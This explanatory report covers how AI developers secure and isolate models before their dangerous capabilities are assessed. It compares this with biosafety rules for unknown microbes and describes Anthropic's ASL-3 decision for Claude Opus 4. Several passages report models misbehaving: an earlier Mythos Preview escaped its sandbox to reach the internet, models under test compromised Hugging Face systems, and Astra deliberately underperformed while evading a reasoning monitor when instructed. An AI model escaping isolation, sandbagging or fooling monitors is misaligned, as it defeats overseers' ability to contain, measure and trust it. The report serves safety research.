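# Security for testing AI models before their risks have been assessed

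## Why a model must be tested before its protection level is known

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or helping a novice make a biological weapon. The results of these tests, called dangerous capability evaluations, help determine how much protection the model needs. A model that proves weak in these areas can run on ordinary company servers and be released to the public with light filtering, while a strong one needs restricted access, close monitoring and serious defences against theft. Several leading developers have published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must strengthen protection.

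How much protection a model needs depends on what it can do, which developers find out by testing it. But testing a model means running it, and running it safely already requires that protection. Someone therefore has to choose the protection for the first tests before there are any results. At that point the model is an unassessed model, meaning that it has no risk assessment of its own yet, whatever people know about its predecessors.

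A developer can get out of this circle by protecting every unassessed model as though it were as dangerous as it could plausibly turn out to be, and accepting the expense, delay and inconvenience. How much of these to accept remains an open question. RAND, an American research organisation, raised the idea in passing in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which suggests that developers might apply strong security measures by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed. The same idea can be applied to a model's surroundings. Default isolation is how far the developer cuts an unassessed model off from networks, other systems and people until evidence justifies something else. Loosening it later, once evidence shows that less is enough, is called a step-down.

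### The points at which a developer chooses protection

Someone can steal a model, and the model can do damage, long before its release. During training, the developer regularly saves checkpoints, each a complete set of the weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The developer therefore has to secure the training computers before training starts, when it knows little beyond how much computing power it plans to use and how its last model turned out. Later in training, the model may already be using software tools to work through tasks, so it acts on real computers before anyone has formally evaluated it.

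A team then begins the first tests by putting a checkpoint in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep whatever runs inside it away from other systems. The team picks an isolation level based on scores from training and perhaps a few quick benchmarks.

Then, often well before testing is complete, the company's own staff start to use the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company gave only to selected partners, reports that staff could previously use a checkpoint as soon as the evaluations during training looked good enough. With Mythos Preview, the company saw early signs of very strong abilities and added a 24-hour review, during which only a small group could use the model while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments. Wider internal use began on February 24. The system card came out six weeks later, on April 7, and most of its results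 concern the final version of the model, not the one staff first used.

The 24-hour review found no sign of coherent misaligned goals. According to Anthropic, the most concerning behaviours emerged only later, in monitored internal use, partly because the review had not tested the model hard enough on long tasks. Internal use was in effect a further test, and it ran under looser isolation than the review.

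Some company rules do cover models that stay in-house. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that has evaluators consider how few people can access such a model and what security keeps others out. This is sensible when the concern is misuse, but it does little about a model that takes harmful actions from inside the company's own systems, since having few users is not much of a barrier there.

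The full assessment comes next, with the final version of the model, more time and usually some outside evaluators (companies, institutes or government bodies that test a developer's model). The developer then decides about release. It may choose staged access, giving the model to successively larger groups and deciding again before each expansion. The release decision is the one that attracts public attention, and it is also the best informed. The developer has to decide earlier, with less evidence, how to secure the training computers, how to isolate the first tests and when to start internal use.

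### Guarding the weights and isolating the model

Security during testing means keeping outsiders and disloyal staff from copying the model's weights. It also means isolating the model so that it cannot reach systems it isn't authorized to use.

A developer can keep a model's weights secure and still fail to isolate the model. In one of Anthropic's tests, a simulated user told an earlier version of Mythos Preview to try to escape its sandbox and contact the researcher. The model succeeded, gaining broad internet access from a system that was meant to reach only a few services. The weights were on a separate system with much stricter security, and Anthropic reports that the model showed no ability to access them.

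OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about the company's model GPT-6 Astra, makes a similar distinction between harm from malicious people using the model and harm from the model taking actions that nobody authorised. Theft belongs with malicious use, since a thief can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. OpenAI notes that the model's own actions are a danger during internal development as well as after release.

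RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, listed 38 ways to steal model weights, and defined five security levels that are widely used to measure how well weights are protected. The levels are cumulative, and each is defined by the attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
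| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Individual professional hackers; capable groups with other priorities |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups; disgruntled employees; industrial spies |
| SL4 | Leading state-level organisations in their standard operations | State-sponsored groups; many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations that such a state puts first |

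In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has since begun to specify its requirements, starting with those that take longest to meet, such as buildings and hardware that a company must plan years in advance. A developer that waits for a test to show that a model needs SL5 will therefore start too late, because the building work should have begun before the model existed.

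RAND's levels deal "exclusively" with the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extends the scheme to a company's research know-how, again with one level for each of five grades of attacker. The measures carry over only partly to isolating a model, because several of them rely on the weights being very large, often terabytes. SL4, for instance, includes hardware that caps how fast data can leave. This cap makes copying a model very slow, but it does much less to stop a model from attacking an outside system, because the commands for an attack may take up only a few kilobytes. A laboratory could therefore meet a high RAND level and still run its tests in a poorly isolated sandbox.

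### Why testers turn safeguards off

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to block what the training misses. Both make it harder to measure what a model can do. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical laboratory knowledge that someone making a biological weapon would need. OpenAI treats 80%, the consensus score of experts, as a warning line. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions fully. When OpenAI counted every such case as correct, the score rose to 90.00%, a deliberately pessimistic figure because the model would presumably have got some of them wrong. Taken alone, the raw score would have put the model below the warning line because of its refusals.

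Adjusting scores works for quizzes, but for harder tasks testers need the model to attempt the task. They therefore use reduced-safeguard testing, in which they weaken or remove the refusals and misuse filters so that the result shows the model's underlying ability. OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version of Astra, one without the usual refusals, for its most demanding biology tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with the production filters off.

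Such a test is riskier than ordinary use. A customer who asks a released model to break into a computer meets refusals, filters and monitoring. A tester makes the same request after removing some of those safeguards, and gives the model good tools and plenty of computing power. This is also when the developer knows least about the model. In July 2026, models under test compromised systems at the AI platform Hugging Face. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the intrusion.

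Testing a model with reduced safeguards also makes it more important to protect the weights. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that testers can hope to find everything an attacker would find only if they have advantages the attacker lacks, such as a version without refusals or the ability to train the model further. Someone who steals the weights has those advantages too, so the conclusions that testers drew from them no longer hold.

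### What a failed test leaves open

Completing a dangerous task proves that a model can do it, but failing shows only that the model couldn't do it with the prompts, tools and budget used in that test. Test results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of software flaws of a common type. Another team built better supporting software around the same model, without changing its weights, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

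Test results also depend on the token budget, more than testers used to assume. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests developers' models, varied how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) the models could use on each task. Its paper *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of AISI's narrow hacking tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated length of task they complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours of skilled human work to 14. A small budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are likely to matter most for severe harm. Developers may be tempted to stop early, because AISI estimates that each doubling of the budget adds only about as many percentage points to the success rate as the last.

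A model sometimes fails a test for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. Mythos Preview could not finish a simulated attack on industrial control systems, but AISI found that it had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the exercise, so the result was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

A model may also hold back during testing. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a formal argument that a model with an ability can behave exactly like one without it, so inferring from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability requires assuming that it is cooperating. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all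 of them for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert underperformance reliably. The experiment tested whether Astra could hide its abilities when told to, and is not evidence that it did so in its real evaluations.

Test results therefore show only the minimum a model can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states more broadly that current tests are not yet enough to rule out a given harmful capability. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that protection has to exceed whatever ability the tests demonstrate, by a margin that nobody can state with confidence.

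A model's failure on a test is still some evidence that it lacks the ability, though the strength of that evidence varies. On a health benchmark, every model that AISI tried levelled off within its usual budget, and a low score is stronger evidence when the curve has flattened than when it is still rising. Barnett and Thiergart also accept that, where the worry is misuse by people, testers need to find only what an attacker could find. If testers who are clearly more skilled than the attackers find nothing, that is meaningful evidence. They doubt that current evaluations meet this standard, and the argument does not cover a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester managed to draw out. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) calls this gap in elicitation the best case for restricting access, because a developer that cannot bound what others will get out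 of a model has good reason to limit who may try. For the same reason, a poor score alone is weak grounds for a step-down.

### What testers know at the start

Testers have some evidence before they begin, including the results of previous models. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and each generation outperformed the last at a fixed budget. A tester would therefore expect the next model to be somewhat better again, but AISI also found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed well above the trend. An old score is also a poor baseline for a new model if the test made little effort to elicit the old model's abilities. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by the testing organisation METR in which, on certain agentic tasks, differences in elicitation changed the results much more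 than differences between model versions did.

The developer also knows, before the first checkpoint exists, how much computing power training will use. More training compute generally makes a model more capable, so an unusually large run is a reason for caution. A run of ordinary size is not much reassurance, though, because better algorithms can produce a more capable model from the same compute, as Barnett and Thiergart note.

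Quick early benchmarks give the most direct information, and developers have acted on it. Early signs during training prompted Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview. In August 2026, while still testing Astra, OpenAI announced that preliminary results were strong enough that it could not rule out the highest cyber threshold in its framework. In both cases a quick result was enough to justify more protection, because strong performance is informative even when the test is crude. A weak early result deserves much less trust. Barnett and Thiergart warn that the milder abilities that should signal danger may appear at the same time as the dangerous ones or after them, and a capable model can most easily fail a quick benchmark with a small budget and little elicitation.

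## How laboratories contain microbes and samples of unknown hazard

Microbiologists often have to handle material before they know how dangerous it is. When a hospital laboratory receives a swab from a patient with an unexplained fever, or a research group starts to grow a virus that nobody has studied, someone must choose the room, equipment and working rules before anyone opens the first tube. AI developers have much the same problem with an unassessed model. Biologists have worked on it for about fifty years and have written down what a laboratory should assume when the hazard is unknown. In a few cases, one can also trace how the first guess changed as evidence came in.

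### Risk groups and biosafety levels

Biosafety rules sort microbes into four risk groups. They also define four biosafety levels, which EU law calls containment levels, for the laboratory and the way people work in it.

The EU's *Directive 2000/54/EC* (European Parliament and Council, 2000), which protects workers from microbes, cell cultures and parasites, sorts these agents into four risk groups. Group 1 agents are unlikely to cause human disease. Group 2 agents can cause disease but are unlikely to spread to the community. Group 3 agents can cause severe disease and may spread, though effective prevention or treatment usually exists. Group 4 agents cause severe disease, may carry a high risk of spreading, and usually have no effective treatment. Because the definitions depend partly on whether prevention or treatment exists, a new vaccine could in principle move a microbe to a lower group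 even if the microbe itself had not changed.

In the United States, two government health agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), define the biosafety levels in a joint manual called the BMBL. The table follows *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), a guide to the manual's current edition from ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals.

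| Level | Work it suits | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-understood microbes that do not regularly make healthy adults ill | Gloves, handwashing, no eating or drinking, decontamination of surfaces and waste |
| BSL-2 | Microbes that cause human disease and pose a moderate risk | Limited access; a ventilated safety cabinet for anything that may splash or create an aerosol (a mist of fine particles) |
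| BSL-3 | Microbes that may cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled | Two self-closing doors in a row, air that flows into the room, safety cabinets for all live material |
| BSL-4 | Microbes that travel through the air and often kill, with no vaccine or treatment; also their relatives, if nobody knows how they spread | Air-supplied suits, airlocks, a sealed inner shell, separate ventilation, a shower on the way out |

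Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The foreword to the CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* describes the manual as advisory and makes risk assessment its core principle, since no single document could cover every combination of risks and precautions. A laboratory therefore can't just use the biosafety level with the same number as a microbe's risk group, and the same microbe can need different levels for different jobs. *Biological Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the manual's fifth edition, explains that the two scales correlate but are not equivalent, because the hazard also depends on the procedure and on how skilled the staff are. For example, a sonic homogeniser, a common device for breaking up cells, produces about 200 times as much aerosol with maximum aeration as with minimum aeration.

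Staff usually don't notice when containment fails. Needle pricks, splashes, bites and accidental swallowing are easy to detect, but they account for less than 20% of reported laboratory infections. Biosafety specialists suspect that aerosols cause many of the others.

*Biological Risk Assessment* also cautions that a microbe may be hazardous even if an infected animal does not infect its cagemate. *Coxiella burnetii*, the bacterium that causes Q fever, rarely passes between cagemates, yet it has caused many laboratory infections, and an estimated ten inhaled particles are enough to infect a person. The cagemate test missed the danger because it did not reproduce the conditions in which people caught the disease. Similarly, a test of an AI model can miss abilities that it does not try hard enough to elicit.

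### Defaults when the assessment is missing

When a microbe does not fit clearly into one risk group, EU law requires the assessor to choose "the highest risk group among the alternatives". For example, if the evidence leaves experts hesitating between groups 2 and 3, the microbe goes into group 3. The rule assumes that the assessor has already narrowed the options, so laboratories do not have to handle every unfamiliar microbe as strictly as Ebola.

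The directive adds several minimum levels, each for a different kind of ignorance.

| What the laboratory has | Default | What can justify something lower |
|---|---|---|
| A microbe that could belong to more than one group | The highest of the candidate groups | A clear classification |
| A virus already isolated from humans that nobody has assessed | At least group 2 | Proof that it is unlikely to cause human disease |
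| Material that may contain a pathogen, in a laboratory that is not trying to grow one | At least containment level 2, with level 3 or 4 where staff know or suspect they need it | For levels 3 and 4, national guidelines showing that less is appropriate in certain cases |
| A microbe without a conclusive assessment, where the planned use appears to pose a serious health risk | At least containment level 3 | A conclusive assessment |

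A laboratory with material of uncertain content "should adopt" level 2. The wording is stricter for work that appears seriously risky and lacks a conclusive assessment, which may take place only at level 3 or above. But this stricter rule applies only if someone notices that the planned use might be dangerous, so it would not catch a microbe that gives no warning signs.

The distinction in the third row depends on what the staff intend to do. A diagnostic laboratory may unknowingly receive a dangerous virus in a blood sample, but it does not cultivate or concentrate the virus. The lower minimum is not meant for laboratories that do either, because far more of the virus could escape from them.

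These defaults matter because official lists lag behind discoveries. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, complained that nobody had updated the European list for a decade and that emerging microbes had no formal EU classification. *Commission Directive (EU) 2019/1833* (2019) replaced the list but kept the warning that unlisted microbes do not automatically belong in group 1, the lowest-risk group, and the minimum of group 2 for unassessed human viruses.

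American laboratories by default handle close relatives of a BSL-4 microbe at BSL-4, even if no one has shown that they are dangerous. Florida State University's *BSL-4*, a summary for its laboratory staff, applies this rule to microbes that are antigenically close or identical to a BSL-4 microbe (so similar that the immune system responds to them in much the same way) until there is enough data to justify keeping or lowering the level. A chart from North Dakota State University gives the same rule from the BMBL's fifth edition. The EU allows a laboratory to handle a weakened strain of a dangerous microbe at a lower containment level than the parent strain, but the laboratory must first assess the risk in its own workplace. This caution seems right, since several research groups have altered a microbe's genes and unexpectedly made it more virulent.

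Strict default safeguards can make a laboratory less safe if they exceed what the work needs. According to *Biological Risk Assessment*, unnecessary safeguards bring expense and little extra safety, and staff who find them a burden may start to circumvent them. The same chapter still advises considering additional safeguards when there is too little information to determine the risk, and keeping them until more data arrive.

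### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to the early 1980s

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and insert it into bacteria. Nobody knew whether this could produce a new disease. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a pause in certain experiments, and in February 1975 researchers met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to resume them.

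Scientists at the Asilomar conference decided to go ahead with most work on recombinant DNA behind protective barriers. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) recommended that protection "should be greater at the beginning" and change as methods improved and assessments of the risk changed. They admitted that the first estimates of risk would be difficult and intuitive. They set out four types of containment, for minimal, low, moderate and high risk, and provisionally assigned experiments to them, expecting to move some up and others down.

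The group assigned experiments to containment levels based on general reasons for suspicion, since there were no accidents to learn from. Combining DNA from two bacteria needed only minimal containment if they already exchanged genes in nature, but at least low-risk containment if they did not normally do so, because the experiment would create something new. Experiments with DNA from warm-blooded animals needed moderate-risk containment, because that DNA was more likely to contain hidden viruses able to infect people. The group deferred a few experiments as too dangerous for any facility then available, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of culture that could make harmful products.

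The group planned to use biological barriers as well as walls and filters, and expected the biological barriers to provide most of the protection. These barriers were host bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory and vectors (the carriers that bring new DNA into a cell) that could grow only in particular hosts. The group wanted these weakened organisms rigorously tested before anyone relied on them. If the tests showed a large improvement, a laboratory could relax some of its physical containment.

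For some experiments, the group also stated in advance what evidence would allow looser containment. Researchers had to keep cloned DNA from warm-blooded animals in the most restricted hosts and vectors, in a moderate-risk laboratory, until they had completely characterised it. They could then use ordinary vectors at the same containment level, and could move to a low-risk laboratory once safer hosts and vectors existed.

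The Asilomar recommendations had no legal force. In 1976, the NIH turned their approach into guidelines and made them binding on institutions that received its funding for recombinant DNA research. The strict first version defined four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment, and it prohibited several kinds of experiment.

Researchers then tested the assumptions behind it. Most of the work used K-12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, and experiments with volunteers indicated that K-12 did not establish itself in the human gut. In June 1977 infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. NIH scientists also tried to produce the feared outcome inside a maximum-containment laboratory. They inserted the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very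 easily, into K-12 and exposed mice to the bacteria. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus.

The NIH first broadly relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978, about two and a half years after issuing them and more than four years after the pause began. Almost all the revisions loosened containment requirements, and by the early 1980s most experiments with E. coli K-12 either needed only the lowest containment or were exempt. The best evidence for loosening them came from researchers who had looked hard for harm under strong containment. But much of that evidence concerned one weakened strain and was of little use for judging other hosts. The guidelines still impose stricter conditions on work with dangerous pathogens and potent toxins.

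### SARS-CoV-2 in early 2020

Health agencies could not wait years for evidence about the new coronavirus from Wuhan, because hospitals needed to test patients immediately and researchers needed live virus to develop tests, drugs and vaccines.

The CDC's *Interim Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for Handling and Processing Specimens* (January 17, 2020) acknowledged that nobody fully understood how dangerous the new coronavirus was or how it spread. The CDC let laboratories do a range of diagnostic work at BSL-2. They could examine inactivated samples with ordinary BSL-2 practices, but had to use a safety cabinet for steps such as diluting a specimen that might contain live virus. The CDC recommended against growing the virus in any laboratory.

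Sixteen days later, on February 2, the CDC added an exception that allowed laboratories to grow the virus at BSL-3. It cited no new findings and repeated its January statement about how little anyone understood the virus. The agency replaced a general prohibition with a containment requirement while the hazard was still unclear. This was probably reasonable, because BSL-3 laboratories already existed and had experience with related viruses, but it was not based on evidence that the virus was safer than feared.

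Over the same weeks, the CDC tightened its rules for diagnostic work. In the February 2 version, it described the safety cabinet as a minimum and asked laboratories to assess whether local conditions, such as a high volume of tests, required further precautions. On February 10, it specified that the cabinets must be certified, added face protection or other barriers for work outside them, and asked laboratories to assess each activity as well as each site. It also now required BSL-3 working practices, as well as a BSL-3 laboratory, for growing the virus.

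The World Health Organization (WHO) made the same split. *Laboratory biosafety guidance related to coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2020), dated February 12, described WHO's understanding as limited but growing rapidly. On March 19, WHO (2020) recommended BSL-2 for diagnostic work that does not multiply the virus, such as genetic sequencing, and BSL-3 for growing or isolating it, because growing the virus produces high concentrations and sometimes large volumes of live virus. WHO also wanted a specific risk assessment before anyone modified the virus's genes, grew it in the presence of antiviral drugs, or infected the same cells with different coronaviruses, since these experiments could make it more dangerous.

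WHO also inferred from the virus's genetic similarities with MERS, another coronavirus, that common disinfectants would probably work. Such an inference is useful early on, but it depends on the new virus resembling the old one in the relevant way.

The EU's general rules would have given a similar result without special guidance. Diagnostic laboratories handling samples of uncertain content would have started at level 2, and growing a poorly understood virus that was already killing people would have required at least level 3. The EU still had to assign the virus a formal risk group. According to EUROGIP's *Directive on biological agents* (2020), a news report from a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, Parliament and the Commission agreed on group 3 on June 11, with added safeguards for workers. Several political groups had wanted group 4, to give workers the highest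 protection. They had a fair argument under the definitions, because effective prevention or treatment usually exists for a group 3 microbe and there was still no vaccine. But group 4 would have confined research on live virus during the pandemic to the few laboratories with the highest containment.

The levels changed little over the next year, and the basic division stayed in place despite extensive research on the virus. The CDC revised its wording on virus isolation in July 2020, and an archived copy of its guidance from January 2021 still carried the label "interim". That month, WHO's *Laboratory biosafety guidance related to coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* (2021) kept diagnostic work of this kind at measures similar to BSL-2. WHO has since cited COVID-19 as a good example of matching protection to the task, because rapid tests are done outside laboratories while virus isolation needs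 much stronger containment.

### Samples returned from space

NASA faced more extreme uncertainty in the 1960s, when it prepared to bring back Moon rocks that might contain unknown life. Most scientists thought the Moon was lifeless, but they could not prove it. A committee with members from NASA and the US health, agriculture and interior agencies set quarantine requirements for the astronauts, spacecraft and samples. The Apollo 11 crew stayed in isolation until 21 days after leaving the Moon. Staff at a purpose-built laboratory in Houston handled the rocks inside sealed cabinets and exposed mice, birds, fish, insects and plants to lunar material.

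The lunar quarantine had gaps from the start. NASA originally planned to lift the capsule onto the recovery ship with the crew sealed inside, but considered this too dangerous for the astronauts. Instead, a swimmer opened the hatch at sea, so air and dust from the cabin could escape into the Pacific. In Houston, torn gloves and faulty equipment exposed several workers to lunar material, and they had to join the quarantine. The people running the programme had accepted strict containment in principle, but relaxed it where it conflicted with the crew's immediate safety.

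The biological tests found nothing harmful, and NASA began releasing Apollo 11 samples to outside researchers in September 1969, less than two months after splashdown. It kept quarantining crews through Apollo 14 and dropped the requirement in 1971, after three landings had turned up no sign of life and the astronauts had stayed healthy. The leaks did no damage because there was nothing alive to escape, so the good outcome is very weak evidence that the containment worked well.

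Mars is a harder case, since life may once have existed there and might survive below the surface. NASA and the European Space Agency planned to keep returned Martian samples in containment comparable to BSL-4 until scientists had sterilised them or tested them well enough to release them. In 2022 a working group of COSPAR, the international committee whose planetary protection policy space agencies use, proposed how to test the samples. The group concluded that nobody could reliably predict whether Martian life would harm Earth's environment, because biologists struggle to make such predictions even for species from Earth. It therefore asked only whether scientists could rule out Martian life in the samples.

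Under this scheme, testers assume the sample contains life and examine portions of it for evidence against that assumption. If they can't reject the assumption with enough confidence, the samples stay in containment while experts review what to do next. The testers therefore have to justify releasing the samples, just as an AI developer might have to rule out a dangerous ability before loosening a model's isolation. No spacecraft has yet brought samples back from Mars, so nobody has tried the procedure on the material it was designed for.

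### Where the comparison with AI holds and fails

AI companies have openly borrowed from biosafety. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) introduced AI safety levels modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels. Anthropic noted that the highest biosafety levels cover specific pathogens that already exist, whereas its own higher levels covered systems that nobody had built. It compared this to "building the airplane while flying it", and put off defining its fourth level until it approached the third.

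In ordinary use of BSL-4, engineers know a good deal about the viruses they want to contain, whereas a developer may not know what an untested model can do. This difference is serious, but it matters less in the comparison with recombinant DNA and samples from space, because the people who wrote the rules for those also had to plan for organisms that might not exist. They could still list the ways out of a laboratory, such as air, waste, surfaces and the bodies of the staff, and block these routes without knowing what might escape through them. A developer can do some of the same for a model by cutting its connections to networks and other systems.

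As with microbes, the danger of an AI model depends on what is done with it. A model answering multiple-choice questions on an isolated machine is less dangerous than the same model in reduced-safeguard testing with hacking tools and a large token budget, just as a virus in a swab is less dangerous than the same virus in a flask. Assigning each model a single level hides this difference. Anthropic's levels formally referred to sets of protective measures, but its policy noted that people would also use them informally as labels for models. Biosafety has separate scales for microbes and laboratories, and specialists still have to remind people not to confuse the two. Anthropic's policy did distinguish protection for storing a model from protection for using it, which partly reflects how the danger depends on the procedure.

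Microbes differ most clearly from AI models in that a capable model can search for ways through its barriers. A virus can evolve, but it goes where air, liquid or a careless worker carries it. Engineers can therefore test a BSL-3 laboratory every year and have good reason to expect that a room that holds one airborne virus will hold another. A capable model can try one route, learn from the failure and try something else, so a sandbox that contained last year's model may fail against a better one even if nobody has changed the sandbox. Anthropic's 2023 policy already listed a model escaping during internal use as a containment risk, along with theft, and the ordinary biosafety levels have no real counterpart for such an escape.

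Stealing a microbial culture also differs from stealing a model. A thief has to carry the culture out of the building and keep it alive, but a model's weights can be copied perfectly while the original stays in place, so nothing is missing afterwards to reveal the theft. In either field, a release may be impossible to reverse. A developer cannot delete copies of the weights from computers it does not control.

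Some differences favour AI developers. A model does nothing unless a computer runs it, so a developer that still controls all the hardware can stop the model by switching the hardware off. Testers can save a model's exact state and repeat an experiment from the same starting point, which microbiologists can't do with a living culture. Testers also can't catch a disease from a model, whereas much of biosafety exists to protect laboratory workers, who are the first people a microbe reaches. Strict isolation in AI testing is expensive and inconvenient but rarely puts testers in physical danger, so developers should seldom have to choose between containment and people's safety, as NASA did when it opened the capsule at sea.

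Biosafety also benefits from outside supervision that AI mostly lacks. EU employers must notify the authorities at least 30 days before they first use agents from group 2, 3 or 4, and must do so again for a new group 3 microbe that they have provisionally classified themselves. The employer makes the first judgement, but an authority can question it before work begins. By contrast, the AI safety levels in Anthropic's policy were commitments the company made voluntarily about its own models.

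Time may be the largest practical difficulty. When SARS-CoV-2 appeared, the CDC could send researchers to BSL-3 laboratories built years earlier, whereas the strongest security level that RAND defined for AI still lacks a complete standard. The NIH took about two and a half years to loosen its recombinant DNA guidelines, but what researchers learned about K-12 applied to thousands of later experiments because everyone kept using the same weakened strain. Leading AI developers, by contrast, now release a new model every few months, and each one differs from the last in the abilities that the tests are supposed to measure.

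## Claude Opus 4: assuming the higher level when it cannot be ruled out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, under stronger protection than it had used for any earlier model. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed this protection, but its tests had not settled whether the model could seriously help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, so it treated the model as though it could. EU biosafety law similarly requires a microbe that might belong to either of two risk groups to be placed in the higher one.

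### From an open result to a higher level

Anthropic was following a procedure in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The policy matches capability thresholds to AI safety levels (ASLs). Each level has a deployment standard to address misuse and a security standard to address theft of the weights. All of Anthropic's models had to meet at least ASL-2.

The threshold that mattered for Opus 4 concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such weapons and use them. Any model that reaches it needs ASL-3.

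Anthropic first does a quick check of whether a new model is notably more capable than the last one it tested thoroughly. If it is, Anthropic does a full assessment and must show that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold, even if outsiders improve it with widely available techniques. If Anthropic can't show this, it must "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It then applies ASL-3 and tests further to confirm that the model does not need ASL-4.

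The evidence did not prove that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic could no longer argue that the model was safely below it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4's predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had improved somewhat on tasks that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon, but was far enough below the threshold to stay at ASL-2. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of these tasks, and some of the outside experts who probed it found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, improved less and stayed at ASL-2.

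Anthropic did rule out the need for ASL-4, whose weapons threshold is the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state programme that already has expert teams. It had not yet written the ASL-4 standard, so if these tests had also been inconclusive, it would have had to give the model protections that nobody had specified. A company can assume the higher level only if that level is ready to use, and a company that has not built it has a strong incentive to interpret ambiguous results as ruling it out.

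ASL-3 was ready because Anthropic had started early. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it decided to strengthen protection for its next leading model even if tests had not yet shown a need. It wanted the safeguards working before they became necessary, and it expected to find faults in the first version. This preparation made it fairly easy to be cautious, though Anthropic expected the new filters to need moderately more computing power and to block some legitimate requests by mistake.

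The higher level was provisional. When Anthropic announced the decision, it said it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. But it did not specify which results would justify a lower level, beyond the general requirement to show that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. By contrast, the scientists at Asilomar had named in advance the evidence that would allow looser containment for some of their experiments.

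A provisional level can easily become permanent, because a stronger model may arrive before anyone has determined whether the old one needs that level. In its policy, Anthropic anticipated a "substantial period" in which it could not rule out the risk even though its models were not demonstrably close to the threshold. By July 2026 the company had committed to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that reach this threshold.

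Anthropic later took a similar approach to a threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 it determined that another model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective (Anthropic, 2026). If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised to do for every future leading model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This precaution was less burdensome than ASL-3, because a report does not itself restrict what a model can access.

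### What the ASL-3 standard added

ASL-2 security is meant to stop most opportunistic attackers, while ASL-3 security must protect the weights from most attackers of any kind. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to meet ASL-3. Most were established good practice, such as allowing only approved software to run on staff computers and requiring extra review of changes to sensitive code. An employee who needed access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expired automatically.

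Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. Such limits slow down a thief and make the unusual traffic from a theft easier to notice. In May 2025 these limits were still preliminary. Anthropic hoped eventually to set them low enough that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights before someone noticed.

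The standard is meant to stop activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, ordinary insiders, and state-sponsored hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It does not cover states that specifically target Anthropic or the roughly ten non-state groups with comparable resources.

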